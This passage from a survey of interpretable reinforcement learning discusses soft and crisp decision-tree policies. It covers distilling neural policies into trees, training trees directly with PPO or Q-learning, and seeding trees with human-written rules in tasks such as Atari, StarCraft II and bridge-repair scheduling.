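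For Mario, 50 recorded episodes produced a list of ten rules, seven of which led to a jump. Jumping was usually the teacher's best action, so the list matched the records fairly well, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the rules performed poorly in play. Coppens and colleagues therefore ran the teacher again, collected the states where its action differed from the rules' action, and used them to split the rules responsible. Over 50 episodes, the refined rules scored about as well as the network. They were also somewhat harder to read: the refined rule printed as an example has seven conditions, compared with two in the rule it came from.

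### Pixels and object lists in Atari games

The usual input for an Atari agent is the screen, and a test on pixels is hard to read even when the tree is small. Frosst and Hinton could display their filters as images because digits sit in the middle of the picture and have a fairly constant shape. One node that separated 3s from 8s had large weights in the two places where extra strokes would close the 3 into an 8. In Connect 4, each weight always belongs to the same square of the board, and the first filter separated games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. The Mario grid moves with Mario, so each cell always covers the same position relative to him. In most Atari games, objects move about the screen, so a weight on a pixel has no fixed meaning because the pixel may show a ball at one moment and background at the next.

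Dahlin and colleagues tested soft trees on pixels in CarRacing, a racing game seen from above. Each greyscale frame has 96 by 96 pixels, so a soft node needs 9,216 weights. The soft trees did not complete the task. Dahlin and colleagues don't explain why, but the trees probably had too little training data, because each experiment recorded between 2,310 and 4,068 frames, fewer than the weights in a single node. Crisp trees of depth 16 or more matched the teacher on each of three tracks. However, the car always started from the same place, and the test frames came from the same laps as the training frames, so these trees may largely have memorized the scenery. They are also hard to interpret, because a decision can involve 16 or more tests, each on the brightness of a single pixel.

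Trees are much smaller when their inputs describe objects instead of pixels. In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Liu, Sun and colleagues trained a network to divide the screen into objects and describe each with a few variables, such as the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar in Flappy Bird. They then fitted crisp trees to predict the teacher's advantage for each action. A standard tree algorithm already needed fewer leaves with the object variables than with pixels, and a slower algorithm that looks ahead before choosing a split reduced the number further.

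| Game | Pixels, standard algorithm | Objects, standard algorithm | Objects, look-ahead algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 1,007 leaves | 204 leaves | 62 leaves |
| Space Invaders | 705 leaves | 375 leaves | 76 leaves |
| Assault | 642 leaves | 315 leaves | 83 leaves |

The smallest trees predicted the advantages at least as well as the largest ones. Liu and colleagues also interviewed twelve people who work on reinforcement learning. All twelve could tell what the object variables meant after seeing how the picture changed with them, but only four could tell what the pixel-based tree was using. Ten preferred the object-based tree to the other explanations. Liu and colleagues concede that the variables, which come from a neural network, may not have a clear meaning in every game.

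INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, starts from a list of the coordinates of the objects on screen, which a separate tool reads from the game's memory. It produces crisp trees and uses no soft nodes at any stage. Some of the tests in these trees are oblique, but only in that they subtract one feature from another and compare the difference with a threshold. For instance, a test may subtract the player's previous horizontal position from the present one. A person can read such a test as a distance or a movement. With 64 nodes, these trees matched or surpassed the teacher on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. Trees with only axis-aligned splits did not get near the teacher's score, even with many nodes.

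These results depend on the list. Someone has to decide what counts as an object and build a reliable way to find it, and outside a simulator there is no game memory to read. The tree shows how the policy gets from objects to actions, but not how the objects are found in an image. A long list can also make the pairwise differences take up too much memory. This happened in some games, so Kohler and colleagues first removed the numbers that never change, which cut the list for Seaquest from 172 numbers to 54.

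TreeQN, which Gregory Farquhar and colleagues published in 2017 and tried on Atari games, contains a different kind of differentiable tree. Its branches stand for the actions the agent could take next. A neural network predicts the state and reward that would follow each action, repeats this from the predicted states, and passes the resulting values back up to the root. Gradient descent can train this whole look-ahead search, but the tree cannot be read as a set of rules because its nodes do not test features of the state.

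### Soft and crisp copies of a CartPole network

Crisp trees are hard to train on reward, but standard algorithms can fit them directly to a fixed table of examples labelled by a teacher network. A soft copy therefore needs some advantage over a crisp one. Dahlin and colleagues compared the two on an older version of CartPole that ends after 200 steps. Their teacher was a deep Q-network with 38,531 parameters, which scored 200 in each of 100 test episodes. They recorded 750 episodes and balanced the data so that both actions appeared equally often, which left 148,452 states. They then trained soft and crisp trees of every depth from two to nine on these states and tested each tree in 100 episodes.

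Both kinds of tree could match the network. Within the confidence intervals, the crisp trees reached 200 at every depth except three, and the soft trees reached it at depths two to five and at seven. Greater depth did not make the soft copies more reliable. The smallest soft tree to average exactly 200 had 52 parameters, and the smallest such crisp tree had six. The soft tree's count includes its leaves, but the crisp tree's count covers only the feature and threshold of each of its three tests. Including the actions in its four leaves would raise the crisp tree's count to ten.

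The advantage reversed in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. About 80% agreement with the network was enough to match its return, and the soft tree that matched it had fewer parameters than the crisp trees that did. A plausible reason is that the right action depends on position and velocity together, which an oblique test can combine. If so, the benefit comes from oblique tests, which crisp trees can also use.

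Dahlin and colleagues also measured how closely the copies resembled the teacher. To measure fidelity on CartPole, they divided the range of each of the four features into ten steps and compared the policies' actions across the resulting grid of states. They also ran both policies from a coarser grid of 625 starting states and calculated the difference between their returns. Neither measure was clearly related to how well the soft trees performed in normal play. They attribute this to the many states on the grid that a competent policy seldom meets. A copy can differ from its teacher in those states without any effect on its return, but it would then not show correctly what the teacher would do if the pole were about to fall.

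### Whether the copy explains the teacher

High fidelity on recorded play has the opposite weakness, because it covers only what happened to occur. *ReShap* (2026) reports an extreme case in decision trees that copy agents for the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Two of the agents each repeated a single action throughout their recorded play, one for 173,506 states and the other for 278,159. Their trees are each a single leaf that always gives that action. These trees match the records perfectly but don't show why the agent chose that action or whether it would ever choose another.

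Even where the records are varied, the same records can lead to different trees. Ding and colleagues tested this by training five soft trees on the same 10,000 episodes with the same settings, changing only the run. They then compared the weights in the trees' tests. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the normalized weight vectors of two trees A and B with $N_A$ and $N_B$ tests, the distance between the trees is

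$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{2N_A}\sum_i \min_j \lVert a_i - b_j \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{2N_B}\sum_j \min_i \lVert b_j - a_i \rVert_1 .$$

The formula matches each test in one tree with the most similar test anywhere in the other tree and sums the absolute differences between their weights. It averages these sums over each tree, then averages the two results. Identical trees have a distance of zero. For comparison, Ding and colleagues measured the distance to trees with random weights. The teachers were hand-written controllers, and the researchers could write the LunarLander controller as a tree, so they could also compare the copies with the original.

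| Task | Between two copies | Copy to random tree | Copy to teacher's own tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, depth three | 0.21 | 0.90 | not measured |
| LunarLander, depth four | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

On CartPole, the copies were clearly related. On LunarLander, two copies of the same teacher were more than half as far apart as a copy and a random tree. The distance from a copy to the teacher's own tree was 0.84, barely below the distance to a random tree. The copies resembled one another more than they resembled the policy they had learned from. The feature importances also changed from run to run. Ding and colleagues designed the cascading tree as an improvement on the soft tree, but it was no more stable on LunarLander.

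They conclude that imitation with tree models is not suitable for interpreting the original agent. They base this on the accuracy lost when they made the copies crisp and on these differences between runs. If one copy attributes an action to the craft's angle and another attributes it to its horizontal speed, at least one gives the wrong reason, and how well the copies fit the records doesn't show which.

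That argument holds only if different weights mean different reasons, which isn't always so. For example, a one-test tree can push right when the angle plus 0.25 times the angular velocity is above zero. If both weights change sign and the two leaves swap places, the tree gives exactly the same probabilities in every state. With the weights scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, they go from 0.8 and 0.2 to −0.8 and −0.2, and the distance between the two trees is 2, more than twice the distance that Ding and colleagues measured to random trees. Their formula doesn't account for such swaps. It also ignores the leaves and each test's position in the tree, so two trees with a small distance between them may still behave differently.

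The records may also leave some weights undetermined. If the angle and the horizontal speed rise and fall together in the states the teacher visits, a tree can use either one and fit equally well. Two trees that differ in this way would both describe the teacher's behaviour accurately in normal play, but they would disagree when the angle and speed stopped varying together, for example in a gust of wind. A reader can therefore rely on a copy's actions in familiar states, but cannot treat its weights as evidence of what the teacher uses.

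The LunarLander comparison is also weak because the depth-four copies scored far below the 200 points that count as a solution. The controller calculates a target angle and a hovering target and uses them in several places, which a small soft tree cannot directly express. Some of the distance of 0.84 may therefore be due to the tree being too small, and the deeper copies, which scored close to 200, might have been nearer to the original. The CartPole figure of 0.21 suggests that copies can be fairly consistent when the task is simple enough for the tree.

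Comparing actions would be more informative than comparing weights. Researchers could give two copies and their teacher the same states, including some that the teacher seldom visits, and count how often all three choose the same action. High agreement would be evidence that the copies predict the teacher's actions, even if their weights differed. It would not show that the teacher chooses its actions in the same way, because a network and a tree can compute the same answer from different features. When the tree replaces the network, as Frosst and Hinton intended, the tree's tests explain its actions regardless of what the network would have done. The network is then used only to train the tree, and a tree that learns directly from reward does not need one.

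## Training a soft tree directly on reward

PPO requires a policy to give a probability for every action and to have a gradient with respect to its parameters. A soft tree meets both conditions, so it can replace the policy network without other changes to the method. After each batch of play, gradient steps on the clipped objective update the tests and the leaves together.

### The tree as actor, a network as critic

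PPO trains the policy, called the actor, with the help of a critic that estimates the expected return from each state. The critic isn't used after training, so it can be a neural network without making the final policy harder to read. Moayyedi and Yang train their bridge-repair policy this way, using a critic with three hidden layers. They also feed the state directly into the tree, omitting the layers that the actor and critic often share in PPO. With those layers, the tree would test quantities computed by a network instead of features that a person recognizes.

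Qiqi Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, writes out the loss for such an actor. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -L_{\text{clip}} - c_H\, H(\pi) + \lambda R .$$

$L_{\text{clip}}$ is PPO's clipped objective. H is the entropy of the action probabilities. It is highest when all actions are equally likely, so this term keeps the agent trying different actions. R is a penalty on the weights in the tree's tests, and $c_H$ and λ set the strength of the entropy and penalty terms.

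Yang's tree averages the leaves' raw scores and then applies the softmax function, whereas the trees in the earlier examples average the leaves' probabilities. In the depth-two CartPole example, averaging raw scores would raise the probability of pushing right from 0.578 to 0.622. It gives very confident leaves more influence because raw scores have no upper limit.

The penalty R pushes each test to rely on few features. Yang defines a test's effective number of features as $1/\sum_j \rho_j^2$, where $\rho_j$ is feature j's share of the test's absolute weights. For example, the test "angle plus 0.25 times angular velocity" has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, giving an effective number of about 1.5. On CartPole, depth-three trees with and without the penalty both scored at least 475 in every final test episode after only 61,440 training steps. The penalty lowered the average effective number from 2.94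 to 1.62. On MiniPacman, a small maze game with 14 features, both trees always cleared the map, and the penalty lowered the number from 9.46 to 1.96. These figures come from one training run per task.

### Q-learning and policy gradients on a four-state chain

Silva and colleagues recommend policy gradients over Q-learning for soft trees based on a small worked example. Four states lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and the agent can move one step left or right. Reaching either end finishes the episode, which corresponds to the pole falling over in CartPole. Every action in state 2 or 3 earns a reward of 1, so the best policy alternates between them by moving right in state 2 and left in state 3.

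The tree has one test, which checks whether the state's number is above the threshold φ. The "yes" leaf favours moving left, and the "no" leaf favours moving right. The best threshold is 2.5, halfway between the two inner states. With this threshold, a crisp version of the tree that starts in state 3 and plays for at most four steps collects four rewards. With a threshold of 1.5 it moves left twice and collects two, and with a threshold of 3.5 it moves right at once and collects one.

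Silva and colleagues fix every part of the soft tree except its threshold. For the policy gradient, each leaf gives the correct action a probability of 0.99. For Q-learning, each leaf holds the correct action's value under the best policy and a lower value for the wrong action. Both methods use the derivative of the tree's output with respect to the threshold. As in the earlier CartPole example, the size of this derivative is the steepness times μ(1 − μ) times the difference between the two leaves, where μ is the probability of "yes". The policy gradient divides the derivative by the action's probability and multiplies it by the rewards that followed. Q-learning multiplies the derivative by the error in the value estimate. For each threshold, they add up the updates over an episode and look for thresholds where the total is zero, since learning could stop there.

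The Q-learning updates are zero at five thresholds, only one of which is 2.5. The policy-gradient updates are zero at just one threshold, which is about 2.465 if the episode starts in state 2 and 2.535 if it starts in state 3. These two average to the correct value, 2.5. The offset does no harm. At a steepness of 10, which Silva and colleagues use in an appendix, the policy picks the correct action with a probability of about 0.983 at either 2.465 or 2.5. A crisp tree acts identically with any threshold between 2 and 3.

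They also integrate the updates across the range of thresholds. If the updates follow the slope of the return, the curve should have the same shape as the return. The policy-gradient curve has a single maximum near 2.5, as it should, but the Q-learning curve has extra peaks and troughs.

This difference fits how the two methods update the tree. A policy-gradient update estimates the gradient of the expected return, so it averages to zero only where the expected return is flat. A Q-learning update moves an estimate towards a target that also depends on the tree's estimates, so moving the threshold changes both the estimate and the target. These updates may average to zero even where the policy is poor.

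### How far the example supports policy gradients

The example shows that Q-learning can have false stopping points even when every leaf is right. It doesn't show how often a real training run would get stuck at one. Some of the five points may not trap the threshold, because the updates on either side can push it away. If the total update varies smoothly and changes sign at each point, attracting and repelling points alternate, so only two or three of the five can trap the threshold.

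In actual training, the leaves, weights and steepness change as well. When the threshold stops moving, the leaves may still change, and that may start the threshold moving again. Silva and colleagues state that their results generalize beyond these settings, but the calculation covers only one feature, one test and moves that always succeed. It also leaves out PPO's clipping and critic, and the stored experience and random exploration that Q-learning normally uses.

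Policy gradients may not reach a stopping point even when there is only one. With a steepness of 10 and a threshold of 6, the factor μ(1 − μ) in state 3 is about $10^{-13}$, so the update is nonzero but would hardly move the threshold. Larger trees can also get stuck on the plateaus that Frosst and Hinton found.

A direct test would be to train the same soft trees on the same tasks with both policy gradients and Q-learning. Silva and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO, so their scores show that policy gradients can work but not that Q-learning would do worse. Vos and Verwer's argument for preferring policy gradients doesn't depend on the chain, because it rests on a small tree's limited capacity.

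### Scores on four tasks

Silva and colleagues compared soft trees, soft rule lists and neural networks on CartPole, LunarLander, the reduced StarCraft II game and a wildfire task of their own. In the wildfire task, two drones must stay close to two fires that spread slowly from the southeast of a map to the northwest. Each drone's inputs are how far north and west each fire is and which fire is closer to the drone. It can move in four directions or stay put. The drones run copies of the same policy and can't communicate. The reward is minus the sum of the distances from each fire to its nearest drone, so scores closer to zero are better.

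The experiments covered trees with 2 to 32 leaves, lists with 1 to 32 rules and networks with 0 to 32 hidden layers. The table gives the average return and spread for the best size of each model, before any conversion into a crisp tree. Conversion lowered most of the scores.

| Task | Soft tree | Soft rule list | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 ± 10.5 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | 87.7 ± 21.3 |
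| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 ± 3.8 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | −86.7 ± 9.0 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 11.3 ± 1.4 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |

The soft models match or beat the networks on every task, apart from a small and uncertain deficit for the rule list on LunarLander. But the networks are a weak baseline. On CartPole and LunarLander, the best network had no hidden layers, so it only computed a weighted sum of the features for each action. With CartPole's two actions, such a network gives "push right" a probability of σ(w·x − b). A soft tree with one test and leaves of 0 and 1 computes the same function. The best soft tree on CartPole had one test, so the two models that tied at 500 were nearly the same kind of model.

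None of the three models reaches the 200 points needed to solve LunarLander. Tree size is probably not the obstacle. The best of the three had 32 leaves, the same number as the depth-five soft trees that averaged 191.3 when Ding and colleagues trained them to imitate a hand-written controller. A soft tree of that size can therefore represent a much better policy than PPO training produced here.

The large gap in wildfire tracking may also be due to a poor choice of network. Silva and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers but always made each layer as wide as the input. Their best wildfire network therefore had eight layers of only six units each, a shape that is hard to train. On CartPole and LunarLander, they report that networks succeeded with only a few of the sizes tested, while trees and rule lists were less sensitive to size, which is a practical advantage for the trees. On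 the other two tasks, they found no clear effect of size for any model.

### Scheduling bridge repairs

Moayyedi and Yang compared a soft tree with a more ordinary network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Their agent decides each year what to do about the steel girders of a bridge. The state is the share of the girders' length in each of four conditions, from good to severe. The agent's options are doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement, which cost 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 2,000 units respectively.

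Each year also adds a risk cost equal to the probability of failure times 100,000 units. By Moayyedi and Yang's formula, this is about 1 unit a year for girders entirely in the best condition and about 621 for girders entirely in the worst. The agent has to minimize the total cost over 200 years, discounted at 3% a year. Nothing in the simulation is random after the start, so a new bridge would go through the same conditions every time under a fixed policy that always takes its preferred action. They therefore start each episode from a random condition. They fitted the distribution of starting conditions to data from 222 bridges in Oregon, but it includes more badly worn girders than the real data, which helps the policy learn to deal with future deterioration.

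The soft tree has 1,023 tests, ten on each path, and 9,216 parameters, about twice as many as the network. During training, the steepness rises from 1 to 100 and a penalty shrinks the weights. Both changes prepare the tree for later conversion into a crisp one. The clipping range is only 0.01 instead of the usual 0.2, so raising an action's probability from 0.5 stops improving PPO's objective once the probability reaches 0.505. Small steps may be useful because a steep tree can change its actions abruptly.

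Across 1,000 test episodes, the soft tree's average cost was 1,577 units and the network's was 1,541. The difference of 36 is slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 30 given the reported spreads, so the two policies performed about equally well. The spreads come from different starting conditions, not repeated training, so they don't show how reliably either model learns. The strength of the weight penalty mattered much more than the choice of model. Making the penalty ten times as strong raised the tree's cost to 3,754 units, while making it a tenth as strong barely changed it, at 1,582.

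### Choosing among a robot's skills

A robot arm is a harder case because its actions are continuous movements of several joints, while the leaves of a soft tree choose from a fixed list of actions. In SkillTree, Wen and colleagues solve this by having the tree pick from a set of learned skills every ten steps. A neural network turns the chosen skill and the current state into joint movements.

The skills come from recordings of earlier robot behaviour. An encoder network compresses each ten-step segment into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a table of eight or 16 vectors. A second network learns to reproduce the recorded movements from the state and that entry, so each entry comes to stand for a reusable piece of behaviour. A soft tree also learns to predict which skill the recordings would use next. The policy starts as a copy of this tree, which has a depth of six, and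 then learns from reward by a version of soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method that reuses stored experience. The objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^+_t - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(k \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(k \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r^+_t$ is the reward collected while skill k runs, and the second term penalizes the policy π for moving away from the skill probabilities p learned from the recordings. The penalty keeps the agent from wasting time on implausible skills, which matters because rewards are rare.

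Wen and colleagues tested SkillTree on two sequences of four kitchen chores, a four-part task called CALVIN, and an office-tidying task. The table shows the average number of subtasks completed over five runs. Both comparison methods use a neural network to choose skills. The first chooses from a fixed table of skills, as SkillTree does, and the second can use any skill vector.

| Task | SkillTree's soft tree | Network with a skill table | Network with continuous skills |
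|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first sequence | 2.90 ± 0.42 | 2.97 ± 0.41 | 3.08 ± 0.46 |
| Kitchen, second sequence | 2.58 ± 0.80 | 2.04 ± 0.85 | 2.82 ± 1.08 |
| CALVIN | 1.90 ± 0.90 | 2.10 ± 0.81 | 2.80 ± 1.42 |
| Office | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 1.69 ± 0.64 | 1.48 ± 0.96 |

The first network is the fairer comparison for the tree, since both choose from a limited set of skills. Neither is consistently better, and most of the differences are small relative to the spreads. On CALVIN, the continuous skills do clearly better on average, so the drop in performance there seems to come mainly from restricting the skills rather than from using a tree.

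The recordings account for much of this success. A network that learned to imitate them directly, without skills, and then trained on reward completed almost no subtasks. The tree shows when the robot switches skills but not how it moves its arm, and in a preprint of the paper, Wen and colleagues concede that the network carrying out the skills remains unexplained. The skills also have no names, so they had to run each one by itself to see which chores it completed.

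### Several agents trained with Q-learning

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, trained soft trees with Q-learning, which Silva and colleagues advise against. Their tasks involve teams of agents that each see only what is nearby. An agent may need to remember an enemy that has moved out of sight, so each test also receives a memory h from the previous step:

$$p(o_t, h_{t-1}) = \sigma\big(w_o \cdot o_t + w_h \cdot h_{t-1} + b\big).$$

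Here $o_t$ is the agent's current observation. Each leaf holds one number, and the average of these numbers, weighted by path probability, becomes the tree's new memory. An agent combines 32 such trees of depth three and estimates each action's value as a weighted sum of their memories.

The team shares a single reward, so training has to work out how much each agent contributed. A second set of trees, which sees the whole map during training, assigns each agent i a positive weight $W_i$ and estimates the team's value as

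$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx \sum_i W_i\, Q_i .$$

With fixed positive weights, this estimate of the team's value is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest value, so the agents can act separately after training. Liu and colleagues' proof of this property treats the weights as constants, but in their formula the weights depend on the agents' values, so the proof is incomplete.

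They tested the method on StarCraft II battles, where each agent controls one unit, and averaged the results over eight training runs. On three hard maps, the recurrent trees won 71.9%, 84.0% and 84.8% of their battles. With recurrent neural networks in place of the agents' trees and the rest of the system unchanged, the win rates were 69.2%, 87.9% and 78.9%. These win rates have spreads of 5 to 15 points, so neither model has a clear advantage. In Spread, a task where agents must cover separate landmarks without colliding, teams of four or five tree-based agents covered 80% to 90% of the landmarks.

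Q-learning can therefore train soft trees on tasks far harder than the four-state chain, and any false stopping points did not prevent good results. But each agent averages 32 trees rather than using a single one. Together the trees contain 224 tests, each of which weighs all the observed features and the memory. Averaging may also limit the harm if some trees get stuck.

Liu and colleagues also trained soft trees without memory, with each agent learning from its own Q-values. These trees did worse than recurrent trees trained the same way on every map where both were tested. The weakness that Silva and colleagues describe could explain this, but the lack of memory and the use of fewer trees are equally plausible causes. Separating these explanations would require results from soft trees trained by policy gradients on the same battles.

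Liu and colleagues checked which features the full system relies on by setting some of them to zero at each step. On a map with three marines on each side, zeroing the 10% of features that were least important according to the trees' weights lowered the win rate from 100% to 96.8%, while zeroing the most important 10% lowered it to 63.8%. The weights therefore contain information about what affects the agents' decisions, even though 224 tests are too many for a person to follow by hand.

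## Starting the tree from rules that people write

A soft tree with random parameters acts almost at random at first, so on a hard task it may rarely earn a reward to learn from. People can often state a few sensible rules before training begins, and a soft tree can represent them directly because its nodes correspond to tests and its leaves to actions. Silva and Gombolay developed this idea as Propositional Logic Nets (ProLoNets). A person writes a decision tree, a program translates it into a soft tree, and PPO adjusts all its parameters.

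### From a rule to a node

Each test the person writes becomes a node. The node's threshold is the number in the test, and its weight vector is one-hot, with a 1 for the feature in the test and a 0 for the rest. Each action becomes a leaf with a 1 for that action and a 0 for the rest. For a "less than" test, the program reverses the signs, so "position below 1" becomes "minus position above −1".

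A rule may also combine features. In the code Silva released for an earlier version of the paper, one LunarLander test checks whether both legs are on the ground by adding the two leg features and comparing the sum with 1.2. The critic starts as a copy of the tree, because the person supplies rules for acting but no estimates of future reward.

Silva and Gombolay give a CartPole example with one rule: if the cart is right of centre, push left; otherwise, push right. The node's weights are [1, 0, 0, 0] and its threshold is 0. The "yes" leaf is [1, 0], for pushing left, and the "no" leaf is [0, 1]. Suppose the state is [2, 1, 0, 3], so the cart is 2 units right of centre and the pole is upright but turning quickly to the right. With a steepness of 1, the node's value is σ(2) = 0.88, and the output is

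$$0.88 \times [1, 0] + 0.12 \times [0, 1] = [0.88,\ 0.12].$$

The agent therefore pushes left with probability 0.88. However, Silva and Gombolay write that the summed leaves pass through a softmax, which would change the output to about [0.68, 0.32]. Their worked example and the step-by-step algorithm in their appendix both omit this step, but Silva's code includes it.

The difference matters most when there are many actions. With a softmax over one-hot leaves, even a crisp tree would follow its rule only 73% of the time in CartPole, which has two actions, 48% in LunarLander, which has four, and 6% in the full StarCraft II game, which has 44. In the StarCraft tasks, the code samples only from the three most probable actions, which raises the limit to 58%. Training can remove these limits by raising the leaf values above 1.

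The example's rule is poor for this state because the pole is turning right and the cart should follow it. Suppose the agent pushes left, the advantage is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Without the softmax, a single policy-gradient update changes the weights from [1, 0, 0, 0] to about [0.976, −0.012, 0, −0.036] and the threshold from 0 to 0.012. The weight on angular velocity changes most because angular velocity has the largest value in this state. The agent is now slightly less likely to push left, but the node no longer tests the cart's position alone.

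### Steepness as confidence in the rules

Silva and Gombolay treat the steepness as the tree's confidence in its rules, since a steeper tree follows them more strictly. They start it at 1 and let training adjust it, reasoning that a less confident tree explores more and can discover actions that the person did not think of.

Because features come in different units, the same steepness makes the starting tree follow some rules much more closely than others. When the pole in CartPole leans right by 0.1 radians, about half the tilt that ends an episode, a node that tests for this lean has a value of only σ(0.1) = 0.525, so it hardly affects the action. In the reduced StarCraft game, Silva's rules test whether two marines are more than 3.5 map units apart in a given direction. At a distance of 6 units, that node's value is σ(2.5) = 0.92, so the tree follows the rule fairly closely. The weak effect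 of the CartPole test may partly explain why the longest run that Silva and Gombolay saw from an untrained CartPole tree was about 80 steps.

### Growing new tests

A person's tree may have too few tests to represent a really good policy. ProLoNets can therefore grow. The program keeps a second, deeper copy of the tree in which a random test with two random leaves replaces each original leaf. The agent acts with the shallow tree, but both trees learn from its experience. After each episode, the program compares each shallow leaf with the two leaves below it in the deeper copy. It adds the new test and its leaves to the shallow tree if

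$$H(\ell) > H(\ell_1) + H(\ell_2) + \epsilon.$$

H is the entropy of a leaf's action probabilities, and ε is a margin of 0.1. The deeper copy then gets another random level at that point. The random values matter because a new test above two identical leaves would never learn, as Temel's proof shows.

In Silva and Gombolay's example, the shallow leaf is [0.5, 0.5] and the deeper leaves are [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9]. The shallow leaf's entropy is 0.693, and the deeper leaves' entropies add up to 0.650. The difference is smaller than the required margin, so the leaf would not actually split. It would split if the deeper leaves were [0.92, 0.08] and [0.08, 0.92].

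This criterion measures only how decisive the leaves are, not whether the deeper tree earns more reward. Two leaves that strongly favor the same action would also meet it, and the new test would then make little difference.

### What the rules and the growth each contribute

One of the two researchers wrote the rules for their main experiments, basing some of them on watching agents fail. LunarLander agents tended to land safely and then keep firing their side engines, so the researcher added more checks for whether the legs were on the ground. The starting trees had 14 tests for LunarLander and about ten each for CartPole and the reduced StarCraft game, FindAndDefeatZerglings.

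Silva and Gombolay then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They trained trees that could not grow, trees that started from random parameters, and trees with deliberate mistakes, made by reversing the signs of a random 5%, 10% or 15% of the weight vectors, thresholds and leaves. The table gives cumulative reward in thousands, which depends on how early an agent learns as well as how good its final policy is.

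| Starting tree | CartPole | LunarLander | FindAndDefeatZerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with growth | 449 ± 15 | 86 ± 33 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| Rules, no growth | 415 ± 27 | 49 ± 20 | 8.8 ± 1.5 |
| Random start | 401 ± 26 | 55 ± 19 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Rules, 5% reversed | 426 ± 30 | 50 ± 22 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
| Rules, 10% reversed | 369 ± 28 | 45 ± 22 | 5.9 ± 1.2 |
| Rules, 15% reversed | 424 ± 29 | 45 ± 22 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |

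In Silva's code, the trees with random parameters and the trees with mistakes cannot grow, so both are fairly compared with the second row. In that comparison, a random start did about as well as the rules on CartPole and LunarLander, and reversing some of the rules did little harm. The higher LunarLander score in the first row seems to come from growth, although that score has a large spread. Silva and Gombolay did not report a tree that grew from a random start, so it is unclear whether growth needs the rules.

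The pattern was the opposite in FindAndDefeatZerglings, where growing the tree added nothing, but without the rules the agent lost more marines than it killed enemies. Reversing 10% of the weight vectors, thresholds and leaves, about one of each in a tree with ten tests and 11 leaves, lowered the score from 8.8 to 5.9. The quality of the rules also mattered. Silva and Gombolay report that with a tree of seven tests the marines spread out and died quickly, and with a tree of 15 they walked around more than they fired.

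However, Silva and colleagues trained soft trees and rule lists on reward from a random start, without human rules, and these had clearly positive scores in this game. The results can't be compared directly, because those scores are per episode for the best of several sizes, while the −1.3 is for one architecture and covers the whole of training. Silva's scores still suggest that the random start failed partly because of the tree's shape and the training settings.

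Silva and Gombolay also gave the same rules to two other methods. LOKI (Cheng et al., 2018) trains a neural network to imitate the rules and then trains it on reward. DJINN (Humbird et al., 2018) uses a decision tree to set the layout of a network, but the network has to learn the tests. In FindAndDefeatZerglings, LOKI scored about the same as the rules it imitated, while the ProLoNet scored higher than both LOKI and the rules.

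### Full games of StarCraft II

The largest test was the full game of StarCraft II against its built-in computer opponent. The agent's state had 193 numbers, mostly counts of its own and the enemy's units. Its 44 actions were high-level commands, such as constructing a certain building, attacking or scouting, and the program carried out the details. Under the starting rules, the agent dealt first with urgent matters such as defence, then followed a fixed order of construction and attacked once its army was large enough. It began against the easiest opponent and moved up a level each time it won more than 80% of its games.

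| Opponent | Win rate before training | Win rate after training | All other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

The other agents included plain and recurrent neural networks, LOKI, DJINN and a randomly initialized soft tree. None won a game in 5,000 episodes, even against the easiest opponent. The tree built from human rules won about one game in seven before any training.

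In this task, Silva and Gombolay also checked whether each update had improved the agent's chance of winning. If the chance had fallen, they restored the old parameters and had the agent collect new experience for a different update. This check is useful only if the agent sometimes wins, because every update looks equally bad if it always loses. The human rules therefore gave the agent early wins to learn from and made the check informative.

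The check also makes the result harder to interpret. Keeping only the changes that don't lower the win rate is itself a search method, and it could improve a policy even if the gradients were unreliable. Silva and Gombolay did not report training without the check, so the rise from 14.1% to 100% is the combined effect of the rules, the gradients and the check.

Starting trees with too many parameters often got worse quickly during training. Silva and Gombolay suggest that many small changes add up to a large change in the policy. Smaller trees stayed closer to the original rules and still improved.

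### Rules from fifteen participants

Silva and Gombolay recruited 15 participants aged 21 to 29, mostly computer science students, to find out whether people without special training could write useful rules. The task was a version of wildfire tracking, in which two drones follow two moving fires. After a briefing, the participants described a strategy aloud, then built a tree on screen from ready-made tests and actions. The tests included whether a fire lay to the west and whether the drone was the closest one to it. A session took about 45 minutes.

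A typical strategy was to check which fire the drone was closest to and then move north, south, east or west towards it. Training then started from each participant's tree. The baseline was a randomly initialized soft tree, which was the strongest of the other agents. The scores are negative distances between drones and fires, averaged over the first and last 50 episodes, so a score closer to zero is better.

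| | First 50 episodes, median | Last 50 episodes, median |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rules | −23 | −7.9 |
| Random start | −87 | −52 |

Both differences between the rows are statistically significant (p < 0.001 at the start and p = 0.011 at the end), and so is the improvement of the participants' trees during training (p < 0.01). The participants' trees had a better median score before training than the random trees had after it. In the published abstract, Silva and Gombolay report an advantage of over 80% before training and over 60% after it. The medians give about 74% and 85%, so the abstract's percentages presumably use another measure.

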